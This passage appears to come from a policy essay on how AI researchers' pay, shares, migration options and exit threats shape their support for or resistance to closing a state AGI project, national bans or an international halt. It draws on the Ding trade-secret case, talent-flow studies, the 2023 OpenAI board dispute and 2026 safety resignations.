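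His outside offer was modest for the field. According to Newser's *Feds*, a young Chinese company offered him the job of chief technology officer in June 2022 at about $14,800 a month, plus an annual bonus and shares. That salary, roughly $178,000 a year, was probably no more than an experienced engineer could earn at Google. The shares may have interested him more, since prosecutors alleged that investors were told he owned 20% of the company.

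Ding then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and presented it to investors in Beijing in November 2023. The Wire China (2026), which attended his trial, described a man who dreamed of becoming a successful entrepreneur. Google might have matched any monthly wage a Chinese start-up could offer, but a salary could hardly have satisfied that ambition, because he would still have been an employee.

He also appealed to patriotism. In an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, he wrote that he wanted to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to international standards. He may have been sincere, but applicants to such programmes tend to write what reviewers want to hear.

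A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had come to want to "make money off the Chinese government", Chhabria wrote (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria had earlier found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, and the theft convictions stand. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing.

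Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that the defence argued Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them. Prosecutors replied that he uploaded more files when investors asked for technical details, and that he had wanted more than his own knowledge and experience could get him. Their experts testified that the documents would let someone skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer.

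If the prosecutors were right, Ding stole files because he did not know enough to do without them. The person who designed a method can explain it to a new employer from memory, but an engineer from a neighbouring team may need the files. A state project that searched its staff's devices would therefore catch people like Ding more easily than the senior researchers who could help a foreign laboratory most.

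### How many researchers leave

The people in these cases attracted attention because they went abroad, while thousands of comparable experts stayed home unnoticed. A better estimate has to start with a group of researchers and follow everyone in it.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, tracks researchers from a random sample of 175 papers at NeurIPS 2019, one of the most selective AI conferences. Those papers had 675 authors, of whom exactly 100 had earned their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three were at institutions elsewhere.

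That is fewer than two departures to China per hundred people a year. With a sample of 100, the true six-year share could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. The study also classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed with an American institution. Slightly more than ten people may therefore have physically moved to China.

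The 87 had good reasons to stay. Forty-one worked for American companies, more than half of them at the largest technology firms, and forty were professors at American universities. The result supports the idea that interesting, well-paid work keeps most people where they are, even when their home country has a booming AI industry. But none of these researchers had to look for work because their government had closed a whole project at once. People who must change jobs anyway are likely to compare more offers, including foreign ones, so a larger share could leave after a closure.

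The number of departures is also a poor measure of their effect, because a government could retain 99 of 100 researchers and the one who left could still found a foreign competitor. Of the ten who went to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took leading roles at technology giants and five became professors at some of China's best universities. Yang Zhilin, who had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than $1 billion, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models.

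China has meanwhile gained ground without needing many researchers to return. A later Carnegie study, summarised in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, found that China's share of top AI researchers rose sharply in three years as more Chinese researchers chose to stay and work at home. The table adds a made-up example in which the worldwide number of top researchers doubles from 1,000 to 2,000.

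| Place of work | Share in 2022 | Share in 2025 | Researchers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% | 271, rising to 812 |
| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% | 464, rising to 684 |

In the example, the United States gains 220 researchers while its share falls by 12 percentage points, without anyone having to leave. The real numbers depend on how one defines a top researcher. Sheehan and Zhuang cite another count for 2022 that gave China 28% and the United States 42%. But both sets of figures are consistent with most established researchers staying in America while more of the next generation never go there.

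DeepSeek is a well-known example. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of the researchers named on its main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent some time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China.

With this growth, a Chinese developer that has plenty of able engineers has less need to import general talent, so an ordinary member of the project's staff would have little to offer it. The few people who knew unpublished methods would be worth more by comparison, because the developer could not get those methods by hiring another graduate from Beijing. The work there would also be more attractive than it was ten years ago, when an ambitious researcher usually had to leave China to do frontier research.

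### Lawful moves and theft

Both Yang and Ding had worked or studied in the United States and founded AI companies in China. Yang learned his field at a university, published his research and went home, which anyone is free to do, while Ding took his employer's documents. A government can reasonably count both as losses of talent, but it should treat only Ding's case as a security breach.

Other cases fall between them. The ASML veterans were free to work in Shenzhen but still had a duty not to reveal the company's secrets. An outsider can't easily tell whether an engineer is using general experience or a protected method. The Project Raven managers did similar work for the same client before and after December 2015, but they needed a new licence when their employer changed. A researcher from a classified AGI project might move abroad lawfully and then commit a crime by answering a colleague's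 technical question.

Confusing migration with theft can also lead to unfair prosecutions. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a series of well-publicised indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States, many of which did not hold up on further investigation. Even in Ding's case, where the evidence of theft was strong, Judge Chhabria said in 2025 that he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would have left the matter alone if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

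### How exclusion pushes people out

The deemed-export rule treats showing a foreign researcher controlled technology or source code as an export, so she can lose access to her work even if no one has accused her of anything. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains how companies in other industries manage this. Under a technology control plan, they set out who may see what, keep logs and screen staff for close ties to countries of concern. Most employees never need a licence because they never work with controlled material.

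Those who do need a licence may have to wait. Each application covers one person, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of partner countries can receive some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. If the information counts as military technical data under a stricter set of rules, the policy is to refuse applications for Chinese nationals.

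AI makes the rule harder to apply, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. A foreign engineer who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon might receive a controlled document just by asking the right question. Just Security therefore recommends that laboratories log staff's prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, and exclude some foreign employees from weapons tests rather than from the models altogether.

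On June 12, 2026, the US government took a much blunter approach. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation.

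Eighteen days is too short to drive many people abroad, and Just Security does not report that anyone resigned over the order. But foreign staff learned from the order that they could lose access to their own work overnight, however well they had behaved. Administration officials had earlier floated a general ban on foreign employees' access to frontier models at American laboratories, until the industry objected. A researcher deciding where to spend the next ten years may care more about this risk than about a difference in pay.

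Exclusion lowers *V*, the value of staying, because a researcher who cannot use the best models may find her work dull even if her salary stays the same. It may also lower *C*, since people feel less loyalty to a country that treats them as suspects. A foreign offer can therefore become better than staying even if its terms don't change.

The engineer Qian Xuesen is the best-known example. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist ties, and when he tried to leave for China, officials held him in the United States for five years. He left in 1955 and became a leader of China's missile programme. He might have gone home eventually anyway, but the government had stopped him from continuing his main work in America and given him a strong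 grievance.

The Carnegie figures suggest that such pressure usually has to be severe before established researchers leave. Between 2019 and 2025 the researchers in that sample faced visa delays, travel restrictions and public suspicion of Chinese scientists, and 87 of the 100 stayed with American institutions. The effect on people who had not yet moved to the United States may have been larger. But visa trouble and the growth of good jobs in China happened at the same time, so the figures cannot show how many students stayed home because of American policy.

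A state AGI project could exclude far more people than the June order did. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them are now citizens, but a project that merged the main laboratories and required security clearances would still have to turn away much of the laboratories' foreign staff. Those researchers would lose their frontier jobs when the project opened, perhaps years before it closed. They would know their companies' latest methods but have signed only company contracts, not the government's lifelong secrecy agreement.

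## What staff would lose under narrow and broad restraint

A researcher who earns $300,000 a year in a state project and could earn $1.5 million at a company has little financial reason to fight for the project. As far as money goes, closing a project is therefore politically easy when its experts can earn more elsewhere, but a restraint that also stops companies from hiring them is not.

The livelihood stake in money is *A* − *B*, where *A* is the most a person could lawfully earn each year without the restraint and *B* is the most she could lawfully earn with it. *A* may be far above her present salary. If a company would hire her next month at $1.5 million, she loses that chance when the company's research becomes illegal, even if she has never worked there.

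### Skills that only one industry can use

Whether people's skills are general or specific helps to explain what they want from governments. *An Asset Theory of Social Policy Preferences* (Iversen and Soskice, 2001) models a worker who may have a job that uses all his skills, a lower-paid job that uses only his general skills, or no job. In this model, a worker with only general skills can change industry without losing pay. The model implies that if two workers dislike risk and have the same expected income, the one with more specific skills will want more income protection from the state.

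They tested this on surveys from 11 rich democracies in 1996 and 1997, which asked about spending on pensions, health care, unemployment benefits and support for declining industries. They based one measure of specific skills on the International Labour Organization's list of occupations, which divides some kinds of work more finely than others. Plant and machine operators made up 8% of the workforce but 18% of the listed occupations, which suggests that each of these occupations needs rather narrow skills. Another measure was how hard people thought it would be to find an acceptable job, which is close to asking about their outside option.

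People with more specific skills wanted more spending in all 11 countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in skill specificity was associated with about a fifth of a standard deviation more support, roughly the same as an equally large drop in income. But the question about finding another job predicted support less strongly than the other measures. Campaigning to save an industry also goes much further than wanting a better pension.

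Evidence on lobbying itself comes from Norway in the 1980s, when oil money gave the government subsidies to hand out. Alt, Carlsen and colleagues (1999), in *Asset Specificity and the Political Behavior of Firms*, found that managers and workers' representatives were more likely to approach parliament and the government together if their firm did a lot of research and its workers could not easily move to other jobs. This held regardless of the firm's size or how much it exported. Such lobbying may well succeed. Egerod and Justesen (2022), in *Asset Specificity, Corporate Protection and Trade Policy*, studied complaints about unfairly cheap imports in 19 jurisdictions and found that governments gave more protection to firms whose assets were harder to put to other uses.

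An AI company does a lot of research, but its researchers can easily move, so the Norwegian findings support opposite conclusions here. A ban on frontier AI work would resolve this by removing the other frontier employers that researchers could move to. Managers and staff would then both lose, and they could lobby together. If the government closed only its own project, companies could hire its experienced staff and would have little reason to help them save it.

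### A worked example

The illustrative figures below describe one researcher who earns $300,000 on the project and has offers of $1.5 million from a company for frontier work and $350,000 for AI work that a ban would still permit. The last row assumes that a halt makes frontier researchers everywhere look for permitted work at the same time, lowering the pay for that work to $250,000.

| Restraint | Best pay without it (*A*) | Best lawful pay with it (*B*) | Yearly loss |
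|---|---|---|---|
| The state project closes | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | none |
| Her country bans frontier AI work | $1.5 million | $350,000 | $1.15 million |
| The major states agree to a halt | $1.5 million | $250,000 | $1.25 million |

A national ban would also leave many people competing for permitted jobs, so $350,000 may be too high. But the gap between the first row and the other two is so large that a lower figure would hardly change the comparison.

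Suppose that after the national ban a foreign laboratory offers her $1 million, which is $650,000 more than she can lawfully earn at home. If her government lets her go, the foreign job becomes her best lawful option, and her loss from the ban falls to $500,000. If it forbids the move, her loss stays at $1.15 million and she also has an unlawful offer to consider. Under a halt, the same offer could come only from someone evading the agreement or outside it. It would exceed her lawful pay by $750,000, but she would have to weigh that gain against the risk of prison.

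If companies double their offer to $3 million, closing the project still costs her nothing, but a national ban costs her $2.65 million. Each extra dollar of private frontier pay adds a dollar to her loss under a ban. High private pay therefore makes staff less resistant to closing a project but more resistant to limits on the whole field.

The researcher's skills are the same in every row of the table. When only the project closes, they are general in the sense that matters to her, because another employer will pay their full value. Under the national ban, no domestic employer can legally hire her to use the most valuable ones, and the best pay she can get falls to less than a quarter of what it would have been. A government can therefore make a skill specific overnight by banning most of its uses, whereas Iversen and Soskice treated specificity as part of a person's occupation.

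A restraint may also cover a single company. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, considers a developer that voluntarily stops its frontier work while its competitors continue. The developer's researchers would lose little income, since competitors would gladly hire them. But the post predicts a stressful few weeks or months and perhaps a revolt, because the people who build the most capable models tend to have high status in the company and might suddenly have little to do. It also warns that departing staff would speed up the competitors, which gives every company a reason not to pause.

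### Who loses from which restraint

Few people on a project's staff could expect $1.5 million from anyone. The next table adds two colleagues, again with invented figures, and assumes that a national ban would also close the project.

| Staff member | Project pay | Best other job before a ban | Best lawful job under a ban | Loss if only the project closes | Loss under a national ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
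| Lead researcher | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $350,000 | none | $1.15 million |
| General engineer | $200,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 | none | $100,000 |
| Clearance officer | $120,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Of the three, only the clearance officer loses money when the project closes. That gives him a reason to oppose closure, but no further reason to care whether the government also restricts the companies. The lead researcher has a reason to care about restrictions on the companies, but not to oppose the closure itself. A government that closed only its own site might therefore hear more complaints from guards and administrators than from famous scientists. The guards and administrators would have less access to journalists, but they would have a member of Congress who wanted to keep jobs in the district.

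The lead researcher's $1.15 million loss is money she has never had. If she moves from the project to permitted work, her pay rises by $50,000. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size. If they were right, her counterpart at a company, who already earns $1.5 million and has bought a house based on that income, should fight a ban much harder than she does, even though the formula gives them the same stake. Staff who had never worked for the state could become the main opponents of a broad restraint.

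But income alone does not predict what such people will do. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Project staff could also resist a narrow restraint because they expect it to widen. If the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that closing the project will lead to a national ban, her expected loss from the closure is $230,000 a year. She might then not mind losing her job but strongly object to an official finding that the work was too dangerous. A government could reduce her expected loss by promising to leave the companies alone, but that would be a strange promise if it believed the work was dangerous.

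### Why anyone would accept the lower salary

If a researcher works on the project for $300,000 a year when she is free to leave for a job that pays $1.5 million, something about the project must be worth at least $1.2 million a year to her, perhaps the world's largest computing cluster or a problem that no company is working on. Suppose she values it at $1.4 million. Closing the project then leaves her $200,000 a year worse off, even though her pay goes up by $1.2 million.

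She may instead see the project as a stepping stone, with two years of government work followed by ten at a company. She would then hardly mind if the project closed early. A national ban would cost her $11.5 million over those ten years, before discounting for the delay, so she could care more about the companies' future than the project's.

Low pay could also leave the government with a workforce that is unusually hard to disband. By the time it wants to close the project, most people with a $1.5 million offer will have taken it. Those who remain either value the project very highly or have no such offer, and both groups have reasons to defend it.

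If the project matched the market rate of $1.5 million, it could attract researchers who only slightly preferred it to a company job, and most of them could leave without much regret. Raising pay to that level for 300 core researchers would cost $360 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a large computing cluster. But the project would have to match what each person could earn elsewhere. If it paid everyone generously for the sake of fairness, each raise would increase what the clearance officer lost when the project closed. If it outbid the companies and paid its researchers $2 million, they too would lose $500,000 a year when it closed.

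If the project paid market rates, a national ban would also cut the researcher's pay from $1.5 million to $350,000, rather than only denying her a raise. That would give her less reason to defend the project itself and more reason to defend AI research as a whole.

All of this assumes that the company job exists on the day the project closes. The job might not exist if the laboratories had merged into the project, which Aschenbrenner forecast and *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes. If it then took a year to rebuild a company that could hire her, she would lose $1.15 million, the same as in one year of a national ban. To close the project quietly, a government would have to keep the companies operating, or at least let their founders restart them quickly.

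### What a halt would forbid

The size of *B* under a halt depends on what the agreement still allows. Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models and ways to train them outside monitored data centres. It also restricts work on new chip-making techniques and on faster or more efficient AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring.

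Countries that signed would also have to stop people from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, so a lead researcher who lost her job could not become a professor of the subject she knew best.

The same article says that research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general capabilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. Someone who had trained general-purpose models could use much of her engineering skill in such work, but not her knowledge of how to make the next model more capable.

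Article IV limits the size of the models she could train. It measures training by the total number of calculations involved.

| Calculations in the training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed | up to about a week |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Inspectors must approve it, and only listed methods are allowed | a week to two years |
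| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited | more than two years |

DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of late 2024, took about three times as much training compute as the upper limit allows. The technical body could make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses it considered safe. For most purposes, though, an engineer would have to work with small new models or large old ones.

Existing models would still provide a lot of employment. Scher expects that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could go on serving them to customers, which requires people to run data centres, build products and answer complaints. One reader commenting on the forum post about pauses pointed out that the people who keep servers running mostly don't care what the servers are doing, and that a pause would most change the work of a relatively small number of researchers. A halt would have a similar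 effect, so the people companies now pay best would lose heavily.

Broad restraint would also affect people who have never trained a model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people, although only a small part of them are core technical staff. Factories could keep making chips under monitoring, but engineers who design faster AI chips would face much the same loss as AI researchers. Chip companies would then have their own reason to oppose the agreement, and their managers and engineers could join the campaign against it.

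Permitted jobs might not feel very secure either. The technical body could redraw the boundary as methods changed, so a new way of reading medical scans might be restricted if it turned out to improve general-purpose models. A cautious researcher would therefore value a $250,000 salary in such a job at somewhat less than $250,000.

### How much the permitted jobs would pay

Scher informally estimates that frontier research effort under such an agreement would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because people would fear punishment, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the rules.

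If effort fell in proportion to staff, about 50 to 500 of the roughly 5,000 technical people at the top companies would still be doing frontier work. Most of that work would presumably be illegal or outside the participating countries, so law-abiding researchers could not apply for these jobs. The estimate therefore adds almost nothing to *B*. It matters more for security, because a few hundred people in one place would equal the core team that Aschenbrenner imagined for an entire state project.

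The other 4,500 to 4,950 would need different work. Measured against the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, they would increase the number looking for applied jobs by 6% or 7%, or less if many of them already attend. For this to push pay for permitted work down 29%, from $350,000 to $250,000, each 1% cut in pay would have to create only about 0.25% more jobs. This is plausible in the first few months, when employers have fixed budgets and few vacancies. Over several years, employers should create more jobs than that to hire cheap and very able engineers.

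A fall in demand could lower pay more than the extra applicants would. Many firms that build on AI models expect better models every year, and their investors might leave once the improvements stopped. But some of the money now spent on ever larger training runs could instead fund new uses of existing models, which might raise pay for permitted work. Even if that pay doubled to $700,000, the researcher would still lose $800,000 a year, because her loss depends mainly on what frontier companies pay now.

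How long they would keep paying it is much less certain. Scher thinks AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Suppose that without a halt the researcher would earn $1.5 million for two more years, until AI systems took over her work, and $200,000 a year after that.

| Ten years' earnings | Without a halt | With a halt | Loss from the halt |
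|---|---|---|---|
| Her frontier job would have lasted | $15 million | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| AI would have replaced her after two years | $4.6 million | $2.5 million | $2.1 million |

In the second case, she would earn $50,000 more a year under the halt from the third year on. Researchers who expect to automate their own jobs soon therefore have much less income to protect than their present salaries suggest. But all the loss falls in the first two years, when a government would be asking for their support.

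## How shares, beliefs and the power to leave shape staff politics

The AI company employees who petitioned for a framework that could slow their industry were putting their own pay at risk. Staff are also influenced by their shares, their beliefs, loyalty to colleagues and the option of resigning. These can matter more than salary, and they don't all lead staff to the same position.

### Leaving and speaking up

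In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He argued that people with good alternatives have less reason to complain, because they can easily leave, but that managers have more reason to listen when they do, because they may lose them. Loyalty makes people try to change things before leaving, so the employee with the most influence is often one who clearly could leave but would prefer to stay.

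A researcher's threat to leave is credible only if *V*, the value of her best job elsewhere, exceeds the value of staying after managers refuse her demand. Suppose she would value her current job at $1 million a year under a new policy she dislikes. Her managers should take the threat seriously if a company has offered her $1.5 million, but they can guess that she is bluffing if her best lawful alternative pays $350,000.

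The threat to resign also works only if losing the researchers would hurt the government. A government that wants its AGI project to succeed would worry about losing 50 lead researchers, but one that has already decided to close the project loses little if they resign a month early. To resist closure, the researchers would need other leverage, such as the ability to continue the same work for someone else.

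### The OpenAI dispute of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission of safe and beneficial AGI, not to investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove him, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who was reportedly a driving force behind the decision (Fortune, 2025). Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his post as chairman and resigned the same day.

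By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with only one of the four directors who had voted him out.

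Microsoft's offer made the threat much more powerful. According to the letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Directors who believed that might have accepted mass resignations if these had stopped the research. But Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. The directors might have lost the company by holding firm, without slowing the research for long.

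Researchers at a state AGI project could make a similar argument if the government closed the project but left private companies alone. They could say they would continue the work in California, where officials would see less of it. This is a serious objection if the government wants to stop dangerous research, but a weak one if it wants to save money. A national ban would remove most of the threat, because no domestic company could hire the researchers to continue their work, as Microsoft offered to do for OpenAI's staff. The government could also keep the project's code and chips and classify its methods, whereas Microsoft already had access to much of what OpenAI's staff would have needed.

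Employees had more than job offers to consider that weekend. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year, and the buyers might have withdrawn if Altman stayed away. Many were loyal to him or to one another, and the board had explained very little. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, later said that people told the staff the company would collapse without him, and that some employees feared retaliation if they didn't back his return. All these pressures favored bringing him back and came within the same five days, so the case cannot show how much the job offers mattered by themselves.

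Nobody found out how many employees would really have gone to Microsoft. Business Insider later reported that many of them did not want to work there. The directors had to decide without knowing this, and the threat worked even though it was partly a bluff.

The staff's victory also weakened later oversight. Altman's allies have since filled the board that could dismiss him, and an independent investigation into the allegations against him produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. In mid-2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but the team received only about 1% or 2%. The shortfall may have had little to do with the revolt, but the employees who had most wanted a stronger check on management were now in a weak position to complain about it.

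### Shares as a reason to resist

An employee with company shares has an interest in the company's future, and sometimes in the industry's. Anthropic's staff gained a very visible interest of this kind on November 19, 2026, when the company went public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under options, which let the holder buy at a fixed price, and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Exercising an option costs $2.91 on average, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). The table subtracts that cost from the shares' value and divides the rest among the company's employees, who number about 5,300.

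| | At the offer price of $83 | At the first day's close, $97.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $232.5 billion | $272.2 billion |
| Cost of exercising the options | $5.2 billion | $5.2 billion |
| What remains | $227.3 billion | $267.0 billion |
| Average per employee | $42.9 million | $50.4 million |

Comparing only salaries leaves out the entire difference between the two columns, which is $7.5 million per employee, nearly six times what Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year.

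Few employees hold the average amount. Cameron cites an estimate by Hill.com that up to 2,800 people have holdings worth more than $10 million and 600 early employees have more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, gives at least 400 for the second group. These sums are big enough to matter politically, even though some of the shares belong to former employees, some have yet to vest (the holder must stay longer to receive them), and tax will take a large part.

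OpenAI's staff had large holdings too. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's spending on share awards averaged roughly $1.5 million per employee that year. That average covers one year's awards, so it isn't directly comparable with the Anthropic figures, which cover everything staff had accumulated but not yet received or exercised.

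A halt would hurt shareholders whatever their jobs. If it cut Anthropic's share price by 40%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $4 million. The lead researcher in the earlier example, who would lose $1.15 million a year in pay under a national ban, would take more than three years to lose that much. An accountant or a customer-support engineer with the same holding would lose as much as any other employee, even if a halt did not affect his job. Shares can therefore lead people who have never trained a model to oppose limits on training. The same people might support closing a state project, since their company could gain experienced recruits and lose a competitor for chips.

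This interest shrinks when people sell their shares. Staff of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before they can sell freely. After that, an engineer with $10 million in shares can move the money into government bonds, where it no longer depends on how the AI industry does. She would also have enough money to quit. A public listing may therefore make staff more protective of the company at first and more independent of it later.

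Companies can use unsold shares to keep critics quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares unless they signed an exit agreement promising not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but few people would have wanted to risk losing theirs. It dropped the condition after the press reported it.

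Staff who own shares can also have formal power over their company's overseers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, is supposed to protect its public mission. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so they would not need to threaten a walkout as OpenAI's staff did.

### Whether government researchers would share the interest

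A government project would have no shares to give its staff, so they would lose none if it closed. A researcher who hoped to join Anthropic afterwards would have a different stake in the industry from the people already there. Companies generally use the current share price to set the number of shares in a new award. If Anthropic promised her $2 million in shares, the first-day rise to $97.17 would have given her fewer shares worth the same total. A fall in the price before she arrived could even help her, if the company kept hiring and later recovered. She would want Anthropic to be profitable in the future, but would care much less about protecting its current value.

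Researchers who joined the project from a company might still own shares in that company, and so might everyone on a team that the government had borrowed from a company for two years. They would then have the same financial interest as their former colleagues, and they might be advising officials on whether a model was too dangerous to keep developing.

American law covers the most obvious conflicts of interest. Without a waiver, a federal employee may not personally take part in a government decision that would directly affect a company if she owns a substantial amount of its shares or is negotiating a job there. The rule doesn't cover a vague hope of being hired in two years. It can also exclude broad policies that affect many industries, and a contractor's employees may be under different rules. A project could require its staff to sell their AI shares before they started. That would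 remove one bias but probably put off some recruits, since the shares might be worth more than a decade of federal pay.

### What AI staff spend on politics

Known political spending by people in AI companies comes mostly from a few executives. Brockman, still OpenAI's president, was one of the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws it considers too restrictive. The fund opened in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Neither gift shows which political causes ordinary engineers at the two companies would fund.

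Staff could easily outspend both. If Anthropic's employees gave 0.1% of the $227 billion in the table to political causes, they would contribute $227 million. Fore reports that the company's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, though much of that may go to nonpolitical causes.

American campaigns must report the employers of donors who give more than $200, so someone could add up what staff at each laboratory give and to whom. The totals would not show why people gave. An engineer may support a candidate because of abortion or housing, and an engineer who supports AI regulation may expect it to hurt a competitor more than her own employer. The best evidence would come from comparing how laboratory staff changed their giving just after a bill threatened frontier AI work with how engineers at unaffected firms changed theirs.

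### Objectors with other options

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pre-training, left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He had been at the company for four months and previously worked at OpenAI, where he still had shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He had accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He said he was leaving the industry altogether (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

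More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for regulation, agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon's pay and skills did not lead him to defend frontier AI work and probably made it easier to give up, since a young researcher with savings and a rare skill is unlikely to struggle for money.

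Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him publicly and stayed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Earlier resignations had come with similar warnings, but this time important people who still worked there endorsed the criticism, as Nolan (2026) stressed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger could surely find another job, and an employee who could not might have kept quiet.

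Staying can have a downside that insiders find hard to see. Hirschman noticed that few American officials resigned over the Vietnam War, even among those who privately opposed it. Each could tell himself that things would get worse if he left, and his colleagues learned to expect his objections and discount them. Coxon similarly said that people at Anthropic had accepted that the race was happening, so they concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible.

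David Robinson left OpenAI in early October after three and a half years, which he wrote made him one of its longest-serving employees (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied the company's major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he urged AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, with layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) counted him among a growing number of insiders raising the alarm.

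Other people leave to inspect the industry. Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton says he left because competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. A good evaluation organisation lets such people keep using their expertise while criticising their former employers. A state project could benefit from the same arrangement, but only if it gave the evaluator clearance to see its work.

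On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He admitted there were real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources, but he thought the safety work inside was failing to slow a dangerous race. He also said that he had himself believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, a motive that salary figures don't capture. As an alternative, he offered his non-profit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

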